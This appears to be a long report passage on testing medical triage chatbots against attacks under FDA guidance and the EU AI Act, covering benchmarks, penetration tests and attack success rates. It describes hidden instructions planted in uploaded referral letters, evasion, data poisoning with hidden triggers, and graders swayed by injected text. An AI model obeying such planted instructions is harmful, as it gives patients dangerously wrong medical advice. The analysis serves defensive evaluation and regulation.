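Benchmark reports would be more useful to reviewers if they followed the same outline. The scope would show whether the evaluator tested the bare language model or the finished chatbot. Duration means little for a fixed set of cases, but the number of attempts per case would be a similar measure. The FDA suggests recording the name, version and settings of automated testing tools. For a benchmark, these would include the version of the cases and any model settings that affect how much the answers vary.

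The guidance sets no pass mark for any of these tests. The FDA expects manufacturers to submit their own acceptance criteria for security risks and the method they used to score those risks.

The FDA names three standards that may partly meet its testing recommendations: ANSI/UL 2900, on the software security of products that connect to networks (UL 2900-2-1 covers healthcare products); ANSI/ISA 62443-4-1, on secure product development for industrial control systems; and IEC 81001-5-1, on security activities during the life of health software. The agency refers readers to its standards database for the currently recognized editions, so a manufacturer should check there before planning a declaration of conformity. The three standards are more useful for testing than AAMI CR515, which describes threats specific to machine learning. But they all predate the spread of chatbots built on language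 models, and a manufacturer would still need to find or write its own misleading clinical documents.

### Exploitability instead of probability

For ordinary safety risks, manufacturers following ISO 14971 consider the probability and severity of harm. For security risks, the FDA says that manufacturers can't quantify the likelihood of an incident from historical data or modeling. It says they should instead assess exploitability, meaning how easily and by what technical means someone could exploit a weakness.

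The FDA illustrates the difference with a software defect that a clinician triggers by accident. Because the defect appears only sporadically, the manufacturer might reasonably decide not to fix it. But an attacker who finds the same defect could trigger it continuously, so the accidental rate does not predict how often it would occur in an attack.

Flaws also tend to become easier to exploit over time. If a penetration tester could exploit a flaw before the product went on sale, the FDA expects attackers to exploit it more easily later. It therefore recommends that, before release, manufacturers either assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a lower exploitability rating that holds for the product's whole life.

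An attack success rate is a percentage, which makes it tempting to read as the probability that a patient will come to harm. For one session with the chatbot, that probability is roughly

$$P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{success}).$$

The attack success rate is at best an estimate of the middle term. The last term depends on patients, some of whom will go to hospital with chest pain whatever the chatbot tells them. The FDA says manufacturers can't estimate the first term from past incidents. So a 3% attack success rate does not mean that 3% of patients will be harmed. Multiplying 3% by a guessed attack frequency is also wrong, and is probably the more dangerous mistake because the result is so reassuring.

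Even the middle term is less certain than it looks, because a benchmark averages over attacks that its developers chose. If the 400 documents use 20 techniques, with 20 documents per technique, and the chatbot fails on 12 documents, its overall failure rate is 3%. But if all 12 failures come from one technique, that technique works 60% of the time, and an attacker who discovers this has no reason to use the other 19. The same technique could work on every patient who uses the chatbot. A security reviewer would therefore learn much more from a breakdown by technique than from the average.

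Attack success rates are still useful evidence of exploitability. A technique that works 60% of the time on the first attempt, and needs only a document anyone could write, is easy to exploit. One that works 1% of the time, after thousands of attempts by someone with access to the model's internal parameters, is much harder to exploit. A reviewer needs the threat model as well as the rate to tell these apart.

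One reasonable objection is that exploitability gives no obvious stopping point. The FDA says that no device can be completely secure, so a reviewer must accept some exploitable weaknesses, and it's hard to weigh them against a product's benefits without an estimate of how often attacks will happen. The FDA has manufacturers assess security and safety risks separately and then explain how they transfer results from the security assessment to the safety assessment. Someone still has to decide how much an easy attack with a severe outcome should count. A benchmark can inform that judgment, but adding test cases wouldn't show how often attacks will happen.

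### Penetration tests and benchmarks compared

Suppose a security firm spends three weeks testing the triage chatbot. It might find that a programming error lets one patient's letter appear in another patient's session, that a staff account still has its default password, and that the filter for hidden text checks PDFs but not photographs. The 400-case benchmark would miss the first two because they depend on how this company built its product. It would also miss the third if all the benchmark's documents were PDFs. The firm could then design a photograph to exploit the gap in the filter, which would be an adaptive attack.

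The firm's report would be weaker evidence about how often the chatbot fails. Finding that one photograph changes the advice for chest pain doesn't show what happens with strokes, infections or feverish children. Reports are also hard to compare. A report might have few findings because the product is secure, the team is inexperienced or the engagement was short, which is presumably why the FDA asks about expertise and duration. A team that usually tests hospital networks might also spend all three weeks on servers and passwords without asking the chatbot any medical questions.

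A benchmark gives every product the same cases, so its results are easier to compare. If clinicians choose the cases well, it can also cover a wide range of conditions and show, for example, that a chatbot handles misleading documents about chest pain but not about sepsis. But it finds only the weaknesses its designers anticipated, and contamination can hide even those.

The biggest practical advantage of an open benchmark may be that a manufacturer can rerun it cheaply after every update. The FDA lists algorithm changes that don't alter the software's structure or connections among the changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity. When such a change needs a new submission, the manufacturer can send less security documentation. That seems sensible for an algorithm that calculates an insulin dose, but it is harder to defend for a chatbot whose maker replaces the licensed model with a newer version,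 because the two versions might respond very differently to the same hidden instruction. The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the change, but a reviewer would need some reason for concern, such as a rise in the failure rate from 3% to 15% on the same cases.

Manufacturers may have to replace a licensed model. The FDA wants them to state when support for each software component will end and to plan for replacing components that lose support. If the AI company retires the model, the existing penetration test and benchmark score will apply only to the previous version of the product.

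A benchmark score covers only the parts of the product that the benchmark tests, so a reviewer has little reason to accept it in place of a penetration test. A manufacturer would do best to use both, and to turn the penetration testers' findings into new benchmark cases.

### The 2025 draft guidance on AI devices

The cybersecurity guidance applies to AI devices but barely covers attacks on the models inside them. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft announced on January 7, 2025, addresses these attacks.

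The FDA gives seven examples of AI risks that attackers could create or worsen. In model evasion, an attacker crafts or modifies an input so that the model misclassifies it, as with the altered photograph of a skin lesion. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts false or modified data, which could lead to wrong diagnoses. Attackers might also copy a model or infer details from it, extract sensitive data, introduce bias, cause overfitting (where the model performs poorly on data unlike its training data), or shift the input data so that performance drifts. Overfitting and performance drift usually happen without an attacker.

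The FDA's list does not explicitly name hidden instructions in documents, and evasion is the closest item on it. The list is not meant to be complete, so a reviewer could still ask about hidden instructions.

At minimum, the draft calls for fuzz testing, penetration testing, and an explanation of how the manufacturer's testing suits the risks of its model. It does not call for an adversarial benchmark or an attack success rate, but a benchmark may help the manufacturer with the explanation. A chatbot maker that had only tested its software with damaged files and run a network penetration test would struggle to explain how those tests address evasion.

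The FDA suggests controlling evasion with adversarial training, which usually means training a model on examples of attacks, and with strict checks that inputs match expected patterns. Such checks suit an image or a blood test result better than a patient's free-text description, which has no fixed pattern. The FDA warns that adversarial training can reduce accuracy and asks manufacturers to explain how they manage the trade-off. To do so, manufacturers would need results on clean and hostile versions of the same cases.

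The suggested controls for poisoning include authenticating the data and checking it for anomalies and tampering. A benchmark is a poor substitute for these controls because a poisoned model can behave normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger, which the benchmark is unlikely to include by chance.

The draft also affects where in a submission an open benchmark could go. For performance validation, the FDA wants manufacturers to keep test data away from the model's developers, partly to prevent "opportunistic tweaking". It also wants them to assess robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in inputs where the risk warrants it. Tests using blurred photographs or letters with missing pages belong in that part of the submission, but a public set of them would not meet the expectation of secrecy. The draft's cybersecurity section has no similar expectation for security tests,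 so an open benchmark of hostile documents would fit better as security evidence. Contamination would still inflate its score just as much there.

The draft was still not final in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finalizing it as a second-tier priority, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027. The same list includes new draft guidance on generative AI, the subject of an August discussion paper (FDA, 2026). The 2025 draft will need some updating because it relies on the 2023 cybersecurity guidance, which the FDA has since replaced twice. Chatbot makers probably shouldn't wait for the final text, since the FDA has been asking more questions about AI security, according to Hogan Lovells.

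## The FDA's 2026 proposal to benchmark generative AI devices

The 2025 draft didn't specify how manufacturers should test a language model against attacks. The FDA went further on August 18, 2026, in a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is considering making benchmarks a regular part of premarket review, and the tests it describes include attacks. Manufacturers can't rely on this yet, because the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what it discusses. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that the premarket ideas appear to fit existing processes, though some of the postmarket ones may need new authority. That seems right for benchmarks, since manufacturers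 already submit other kinds of bench tests.

Formal guidance may be years away. The law firm Covington (2026), in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, points out that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued the main guidance only years later. According to the FDA Law Blog's *CDRH's FY 2027 Proposed Guidances* (2026), on October 1, 2026, the agency put guidance on risk and evidence for generative AI devices on its "under construction" list of documents it intends to develop as resources permit. The FDA also plans draft guidance for a narrower group, conversational devices for mental disorders.

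Until then, the FDA may make policy through its decisions on individual products, as it did with earlier AI devices. It's not entirely clear whether it has already authorized a generative AI device. A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites an UpDoc product, cleared in December 2025, that uses a language model for conversation, backed by a fixed protocol. The two accounts may differ only over what counts as a generative AI device. Innolitics is a consultancy that takes AI products through FDA review, and it has campaigned since 2024 for several ideas that the FDA now discusses, so its enthusiasm for the FDA's paper deserves some skepticism. Its article also gives the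 most detailed account of the proposed tests.

### The risk grid

The FDA would first place each function of a product on a grid with two axes. The first axis is what the function does, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, lists four positions on it: giving information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a risk score for future heart disease; giving information that does, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care; acting under a health professional's supervision; and acting fully autonomously. The second axis is the consequences of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe.

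Both axes affect the risk ranking. According to Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both only provide information. Similarly, a system that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The triage chatbot directs action, and its mistakes could be fatal. Adding "talk to your doctor" to each reply would not make it less directive. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients should rank higher because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. The agency would judge a conversational product over a realistic exchange, since a chatbot may begin with general information and end by telling someone what to do. It would count advice as an error if it is too urgent or not urgent enough.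 Counting overly urgent advice matters for the impatient patient who tries different wordings to be seen sooner.

Devices in riskier positions on the grid would need more evidence, but Covington notes that the FDA does not say how much scrutiny each region would receive, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. Lenz compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, because an incorrect output is more likely to cause harm when nobody oversees the device.

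The grid also doesn't account for how easily someone could cause the incorrect output. Suppose two triage chatbots give the same advice to the same patients, but one accepts uploaded documents and the other accepts only typed answers. They would occupy the same place on the grid, although only the first is exposed to hidden text in a letter. A manufacturer that used the grid alone to decide how much attack testing to do would treat them alike, so it would still need the exploitability assessment from the cybersecurity guidance.

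### Ten things to benchmark

A chatbot that accepts free text can receive effectively unlimited inputs, and the FDA concedes that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted in Digital Health Insights). The agency is therefore considering a "competency-based" evaluation, inspired by the exams, supervised practice and periodic reevaluation that doctors go through. A device would first be tested on a set of benchmarks. It would then go through clinical confirmation, in which the manufacturer checks its performance under conditions closer to real care.

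Lenz describes the benchmarking stage as non-clinical evaluation that uses well-defined, reusable tests and datasets to measure performance at one point in time. In Lenz's view, the two stages are essentially verification and validation, which device engineers already use to check whether a product meets its specifications and its users' needs. If so, the new terms change little, and a submission could include an adversarial benchmark as another verification test.

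Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover.

| Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| S.1 Safety-critical recognition and escalation | How soon the device escalates as symptoms develop, whether it reassures too readily, and errors of urgency in both directions |
| S.2 Scope maintenance and boundary adherence | Whether it keeps to its intended role under attack or pressure without refusing proper requests |
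| S.3 Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | False confidence where information is disputed or out of date |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, drug interactions, contraindications and special populations |
| E.2 Information gathering and analysis | Follow-up questions, the range of diagnoses considered, and settling on one too early |
| E.3 Quantitative and measurement analysis | Doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
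| E.4 Communication and comprehension | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language and users' tendency to trust a machine too much |
| R.1 Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Stability over repeated runs, rewordings, reordered inputs and long conversations |
| R.2 Subgroup performance | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| A.1 Agentic competencies | Safe planning, noticing errors in other software, and human checks before irreversible steps |

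The FDA does not expect every element to apply to every device. A.1 probably would not apply to the triage chatbot, because the chatbot gives advice and takes no action, but most of the other elements would.

### Attacks and boundaries

Scope maintenance and boundary adherence (S.2) is the element closest to an adversarial benchmark. According to Innolitics, it covers four kinds of pressure. In adversarial prompting, a user words a request to get the system to break its rules. Prompt injection puts instructions into material the system reads, such as the hidden text in the referral letter. Emotional manipulation exploits the system's tendency to accommodate users, as when a desperate user begs for something it should not provide. In drift, a long conversation gradually takes the system outside its role, perhaps without anyone intending it.

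Over-refusal would also count as a failure, which addresses the earlier objection that an attack benchmark can favor chatbots that refuse everything. To detect over-refusal, an evaluator needs to give the chatbot clean versions of the same documents and count how often it fails to use them.

The element's name could mislead a manufacturer, however. When the hidden text makes the chatbot tell a patient with crushing chest pain to book an appointment, the chatbot stays in its role and gives one of its four permitted levels of advice, but the wrong one. A test that looked only for out-of-scope answers would pass this reply. Under element S.1, the reply would be a failure to escalate, but a manufacturer could test S.1 using only honest patients. A useful adversarial benchmark therefore has to combine the attacks of S.2 with the clinical outcomes of S.1. The 400 cases do this because the evaluator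 compares each reply with the clinicians' answer.

Drift is harder to put into a fixed set of cases. A patient's second message depends on the chatbot's first reply, so a script written in advance soon stops making sense. An evaluator can have a person or another AI system play the patient, but then two chatbots will face different conversations, which makes their scores harder to compare. Evaluators can partly solve this by keeping the patient's history, goal and number of messages the same and letting only the wording vary.

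The list of attack types also does not specify a threat model, so two manufacturers could both report results for prompt injection but have tested very different things.

### Variation without an attacker

Robustness, reliability and reproducibility (R.1) covers variation in ordinary use. Two patients may describe the same pain in different words or mention a medication at different points, or one patient may ask the same question twice. A safe chatbot should give the same level of advice each time.

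Repeated runs show whether a chatbot fails consistently on a few cases or occasionally on many. Suppose an evaluator runs each of the 400 cases ten times and the chatbot fails in 120 of the 4,000 runs, a rate of 3%. It might fail every time on 12 cases and never on the rest, or it might fail once in ten runs on each of 120 cases. The first chatbot has a specific gap, perhaps in how it reads one kind of document, that its maker can look for and fix. The second is unreliable on 30% of the cases, but a single run of the benchmark would reveal only about 12 of them, and mostly different ones each time. An attacker who can retry would also do much better against the second chatbot.

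R.1 therefore supplies a number that S.2 needs, the chance that one attempt succeeds. The formula for repeated attempts depends on it, and a single run isn't enough to estimate it for a particular case. The two elements still need separate scores, since a chatbot that gives steady answers to honest patients may also reliably obey hidden instructions. Rewording is also useful with an open benchmark, because a large drop in the score on reworded cases would suggest that the model had learned the published ones.

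### How manufacturers would run the tests

Under the FDA's first principle, the manufacturer tests the "final user-facing device", configured as patients will use it, and not the foundation model alone. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies build on, like the one inside the triage chatbot. This would stop manufacturers from just citing the model's score on a public leaderboard, which is a common shortcut. It also makes an open benchmark harder to run, because the benchmark's developers have to supply cases in a form that different products can accept, and one chatbot may take PDFs while another takes only photographs.

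The manufacturer would also fix its methods and acceptance criteria before testing, and base its scoring rules on clinical guidelines or have experts validate them. The people judging the answers would be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model.

According to Innolitics, the FDA adds that its expectations about independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (large language model). Innolitics takes this to mean that the agency would accept AI graders that are independent and qualified. The sentence implies that a manufacturer might use one, but it doesn't specify how accurate the grader must be. The independence requirement could be awkward in practice, because if the triage chatbot runs on one company's model, a second model from the same company is not an independent judge. According to the FDA's summary of an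 earlier advisory committee meeting, an agency scientist named Badano also warned that automated evaluation needs careful oversight to avoid leakage between models.

Attack tests are harder to grade because a grader that reads the uploaded letter also reads the hidden text, which might influence its verdict too. The triage chatbot avoids most of this problem because an ordinary program can compare its four levels of advice with the clinicians' answers. Free-text explanations can't be compared this way, so the evaluator of a product that writes them would have to keep the attack away from the grader or check a sample by hand.

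The FDA names three weaknesses of publicly available benchmarks: contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness. Saturation means that most products score near the top, so the test no longer distinguishes them, and lack of representativeness means that the cases don't resemble the patients and conditions the device will encounter.

Saturation and representativeness work differently for attacks. A product can reach the top score on an attack benchmark because it has become secure or because the attacks are old, and the score alone does not show which. Attacks also have no stable base rate, so an adversarial benchmark cannot offer a representative sample. At most, it can offer realistic documents and a credible range of techniques.

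The FDA is considering whether qualified independent third parties could support benchmarking, maintain the datasets, run parts of the assessment or judge the answers, according to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). A third party that maintained the data could keep some cases secret. The agency has not concluded from the weaknesses described above that each manufacturer should write its own test.

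The biggest gap is how to set the pass mark. Lenz objects that the FDA asks for predetermined acceptance criteria without discussing how manufacturers should construct the design requirements behind them, and suggests that this question should come before risk and assessment. For open-ended answers, Innolitics reports that the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. That comparison works for the genuine discharge letter about a healed fracture, which could mislead a nurse too, but it works badly for hidden text, which a nurse never sees. The human failure rate for that attack is zero, and no chatbot that reads documents could be sure of matching it, so someone would have to choose a tolerable rate on other grounds.

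### Clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may miss problems with users, workflows and patient populations. It is considering five ways for a manufacturer to confirm performance, in increasing order of rigor and patient exposure:

- running the device on past inputs from real patients
- shadow deployment, where the device runs in a live clinic but nobody acts on its output
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
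- having clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases
- a prospective study, which may be a randomized trial

A manufacturer would choose according to risk, and the FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. The agency also asks how to set sample sizes, which Lenz expects to be the main challenge.

Most of these methods would provide very little evidence about attacks. If, as assumed earlier, hidden text appears in 1 of every 10,000 uploads and works 30% of the time, a shadow deployment that processed 10,000 uploads would have only about a 26% chance of including a successful attack. If it found none, the manufacturer would have learned almost nothing about security. The actors are an exception, because an evaluator could give some of them prepared documents or ask them to push for faster care. Otherwise, evidence about attacks has to come from the benchmarking stage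 and penetration tests.

Unlike a benchmark, clinical confirmation can show what patients do with bad advice, at least when the advice comes from an actor's script or a past case. This evidence can help estimate how often a successful attack would lead to harm.

### Changes after release

Generative AI products can change when the manufacturer updates them, when a model evolves, or when the foundation model's developer alters it. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitored it more closely afterward. Crowell & Moring describes three forms of monitoring: periodically rerunning the benchmarks against preset thresholds, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declining performance.

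Innolitics strongly favors this trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model months before launch and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Lenz is more doubtful, noting that the FDA offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

Relying on monitoring after release instead of testing before it is harder to justify for attacks than for ordinary errors. Ordinary errors tend to accumulate steadily, so a monthly review can catch them in time. A successful attack can spread within days and reach many patients before the next review. A clinician who reads a sample of conversations also may not see the hidden text that caused a bad answer. Monitoring is still necessary because new attack techniques appear after release, but it's a poor reason to skip attack tests beforehand.

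Repeating the benchmark after a change is more promising. The manufacturer would test the modified device on the same capabilities as before. This could be done under a predetermined change control plan, a document in the original submission that describes planned changes and can allow them without a new submission. An open benchmark is easy to run again. But if the chatbot's failure rate falls from 3% to 1% after the AI company replaces its model, the new model may be safer, or it may have been trained on the published cases.

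A manufacturer could tell these explanations apart by running the old and new versions on the same fresh, unpublished cases, so it would not matter whether the new batch was harder than the last one. The AI company would have to keep the old version available for a while. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate fixed model versions and notice of changes in their contracts, which would make the comparison possible.

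The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file for foundation models. An AI company would give the agency confidential information about its model, and device manufacturers could refer to the file with the company's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, compares this to a drug review in which the maker of a gel capsule tells the FDA its ingredients without telling the drug company. According to Innolitics, the file could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its guardrails and a commitment to announce updates.

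A file like this would not authorize the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes, and each manufacturer would still have to prove that its own device was safe and effective. The file could help with contamination, because a reviewer who knew when the AI company collected its data, and from where, could judge whether the 400 cases were likely to be in it. The manufacturer would not need to see the file. However, AI companies have little incentive to take part, which the FDA acknowledges by asking what would make the scheme useful.

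### What commenters want

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. RAPS, in *GenAI*, counted more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and foundation model developers, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that the FDA should develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies instead of alone. The consensus process described earlier would give companies a vote on how difficult the tests of their own products are.

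The Chamber also wants tests of specific tasks under defined conditions of use. It objects to broad claims of "competency" because they suggest that a system has a general, humanlike ability. Its examples of suitable tasks include gathering information from patients, recognizing when to escalate, and responding as new facts emerge. These are close to the FDA's own elements, which the agency already intends to choose by intended use, so part of the dispute is over the word "competency." But the Chamber is right that broad claims can mislead. If a chatbot passes a test on hidden text in discharge letters, calling the result a safety competency would encourage people to assume much more than the test showed.

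The Chamber supports the risk grid's two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on it. It warns that if a small change in position brought a much heavier burden, companies would design their products around the boundary instead of the risk. Companies could respond the same way to a benchmark that applied to only one region of the grid.

The clearest support for shared benchmarks comes from Innolitics, which said it would file a comment. It favors a common test because reviewers could compare scores across submissions, which they can't do when every manufacturer writes its own. In an earlier letter, the technology trade group CTA had complained that no standardized protocols exist for proving the clinical accuracy of generative AI. Shared tests would address that complaint regardless of who wrote them.

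Some of the doubts concern who would run the tests. RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach* reports that AdvaMed, the main trade group for device makers, opposed outside quality assurance laboratories in an earlier consultation. AdvaMed argued that they might duplicate the FDA's work and lack the context to evaluate products accurately. In another consultation, on monitoring AI devices, it preferred existing quality rules and international consensus standards, according to MedTech Dive. Both positions predate the August paper, but they suggest that AdvaMed would prefer a published standard to an outside examiner. Publishing all the cases in an adversarial benchmark would weaken it, because manufacturers could tune their products to those cases. At the advisory committee meeting, Badano also warned that benchmarks carry a risk of overfitting to particular data.

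Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. This is mostly right for adversarial attacks, because a hospital can't see a chatbot's instructions or filters and has few people who could test them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should be responsible for keeping their products working well but don't always do so. Owens welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring and thought hospitals should still vet what they buy.

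Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. The FDA's proposal would not provide it. Hall Render (2026) explains in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* that the FDA's paper is relevant only where a function meets the definition of a medical device. A patient with chest pain who asks a general-purpose chatbot for advice may be using a product that never has to undergo the proposed benchmark testing.

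## What regulators outside the United States accept

In the European Union, organizations called notified bodies carry out most premarket reviews of medical devices, and no central agency would receive the triage chatbot's test results. National authorities designate and supervise the notified bodies, and each manufacturer chooses and pays one. If the notified body is satisfied that the product meets the requirements of the Medical Device Regulation, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

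The chatbot's maker would need a notified body, unlike most makers of the lowest-risk devices, because the regulation puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in Class IIa or higher. The regulation requires manufacturers to develop and validate software according to the state of the art and to consider information security, but it does not mention adversarial examples or benchmarks. A notified body therefore has to judge for itself whether 400 cases with misleading documents are a good test, and another might disagree.

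### The presumption of conformity

A harmonized standard would remove much of that uncertainty. The European Commission requests such a standard from one of Europe's three official standards organizations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) and then lists it in the EU's Official Journal. If a product meets the standard, authorities and notified bodies presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that harmonized standards are voluntary. A manufacturer can submit results from an open benchmark instead, but must then persuade the notified body that the benchmark is suitable.

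FDA recognition has a similar effect, since the agency must generally accept a declaration of conformity to a recognized standard. The European route is harder for outsiders to start. Anyone can ask the FDA to recognize an existing standard, but a harmonized standard begins with a request from the Commission. The university group would have to persuade a committee already working on such a request to adopt its cases. The term "declaration of conformity" also has a different meaning in the EU, where the declaration covers the whole product and all the EU law that applies to it, rather than one standard.

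If the 400 test cases were printed in a harmonized standard, they would be hard to keep secret, and AI companies could train on them. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonized standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. An AI product is high-risk if it falls under certain EU product safety laws, including the Medical Device Regulation, and needs a third-party assessment. The chatbot meets both conditions.

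Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use the systems. They must also resist unauthorized third parties who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

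Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses model evasion more explicitly than US device law, since the FDA discusses it only in draft guidance. But the article gives testers little guidance. Tamponi and colleagues object that it sets general objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds.

It's also unclear which attackers Article 15 covers. Someone who hides text in a referral letter is plainly a third party. A patient who tries different wordings to be seen sooner is an authorized user, so a manufacturer could argue that the duty to resist attacks doesn't apply. The duty to withstand errors from interaction with people probably still applies. If so, a benchmark made up entirely of hidden-text attacks would leave part of the article untested.

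The article's clause on benchmarks requires the Commission to encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with organizations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. Manufacturers don't have to run a benchmark, and a good score has no legal effect. The clause names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, the category in which the Act places adversarial examples. The clause also mentions other relevant performance metrics, which could cover attack tests. As Tamponi and colleagues note, the Act does not specify what counts as an appropriate benchmark or who should create and maintain it.

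### When Article 15 will apply to devices

None of this binds medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. The lawmakers blamed late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. They did not change the wording of Article 15.

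Products already on the market get a further exemption. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a product before the deadline, it can keep selling that product without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A chatbot released in July 2028 could therefore avoid Article 15 for years. Replacing the licensed language model might well count as a significant change, but a manufacturer would have an incentive to argue that it doesn't.

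Article 15 may also eventually apply to devices only in part. The European Parliament and Council told the Commission to specify, by August 2, 2027, where it will limit the Act's requirements because a product law already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission would probably have difficulty finding equivalent protection against adversarial examples in a device regulation that never mentions them. It could more easily find an overlap in risk management.

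The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 16, 2025) would go much further. It would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). Article 15 does not apply directly to products in Section B, and similar requirements take effect only when lawmakers add them to the law covering that product. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

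If devices stay there, the notified body will check Article 15 during its device assessment, so the chatbot won't need a separate assessment. Bodies that already assess devices can do this if their competence has been verified, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. Each designation will list the kinds of AI the body may assess, and generative AI has its own code. That seems wise, because assessing image classifiers does little to prepare a body to judge a test that hides instructions in letters.

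The Act could also help a manufacturer get information about a model it licenses. The manufacturer and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the manufacturer needs to comply, and under the amendments either can be fined for failing to do so. By contrast, the FDA's proposed master file for foundation models would be voluntary. A European chatbot maker would therefore be in a stronger position to ask whether the benchmark cases were in the training data, though the Act doesn't list that question among those a supplier must answer.

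High-risk systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Medical devices can't use this new route because the Act excludes them.

### The missing robustness standard

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the two organizations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed one harmonized standard, and the rest were still in development.

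The completed standard, EN 18286, specifies how an organization that provides AI systems should set up and maintain its quality management system. It is not specific to any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took legal effect on October 14, 2026, when the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Like AAMI CR515 in the United States, it would give a reviewer no evidence about how a chatbot handles hidden text.

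Europe has adopted a technical report on robustness, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which surveys ways of assessing neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues describe it as highly generic. A second part covers formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a model's behavior. A planned third part should cover adversarial robustness and distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on, such as scans from another country. An attack test would most likely appear in this third part, but its level of detail was uncertain when Tamponi and colleagues wrote, and the series covers neural networks in general, not clinical products.

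In its request, the Commission calls for concrete, verifiable specifications, including testing procedures, and for at least a range of technical options with guidance on choosing among them. The request also allows specifications for particular domains. A standard for all high-risk AI could hardly set a single limit on failures under attack, because a 2% failure rate has different consequences in software that screens job applications than in software that advises people with chest pain.

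Two other routes might produce a test for devices. The July 2026 amendments require the Commission to request standards that serve both the AI Act and the product safety laws, and one on attacks against medical software would be sensible. If the standards organizations fail to deliver, the Commission can also adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules and carry a similar presumption of conformity.

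### Whether robustness depends on context

Tamponi and colleagues think that general AI standards aren't enough on their own, because robustness is not a fixed property of a system. An evaluator has to state what should remain stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system should withstand ("robustness to what"), and they argue that the right choices depend on the use, the data and the model. For the chatbot, the level of advice should stay the same when a letter contains hidden text, but the wording of the reply can vary.

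The main example compares two studies of classifiers that look for disease in medical images. Both classifiers are convolutional neural networks, a common design for analyzing images.

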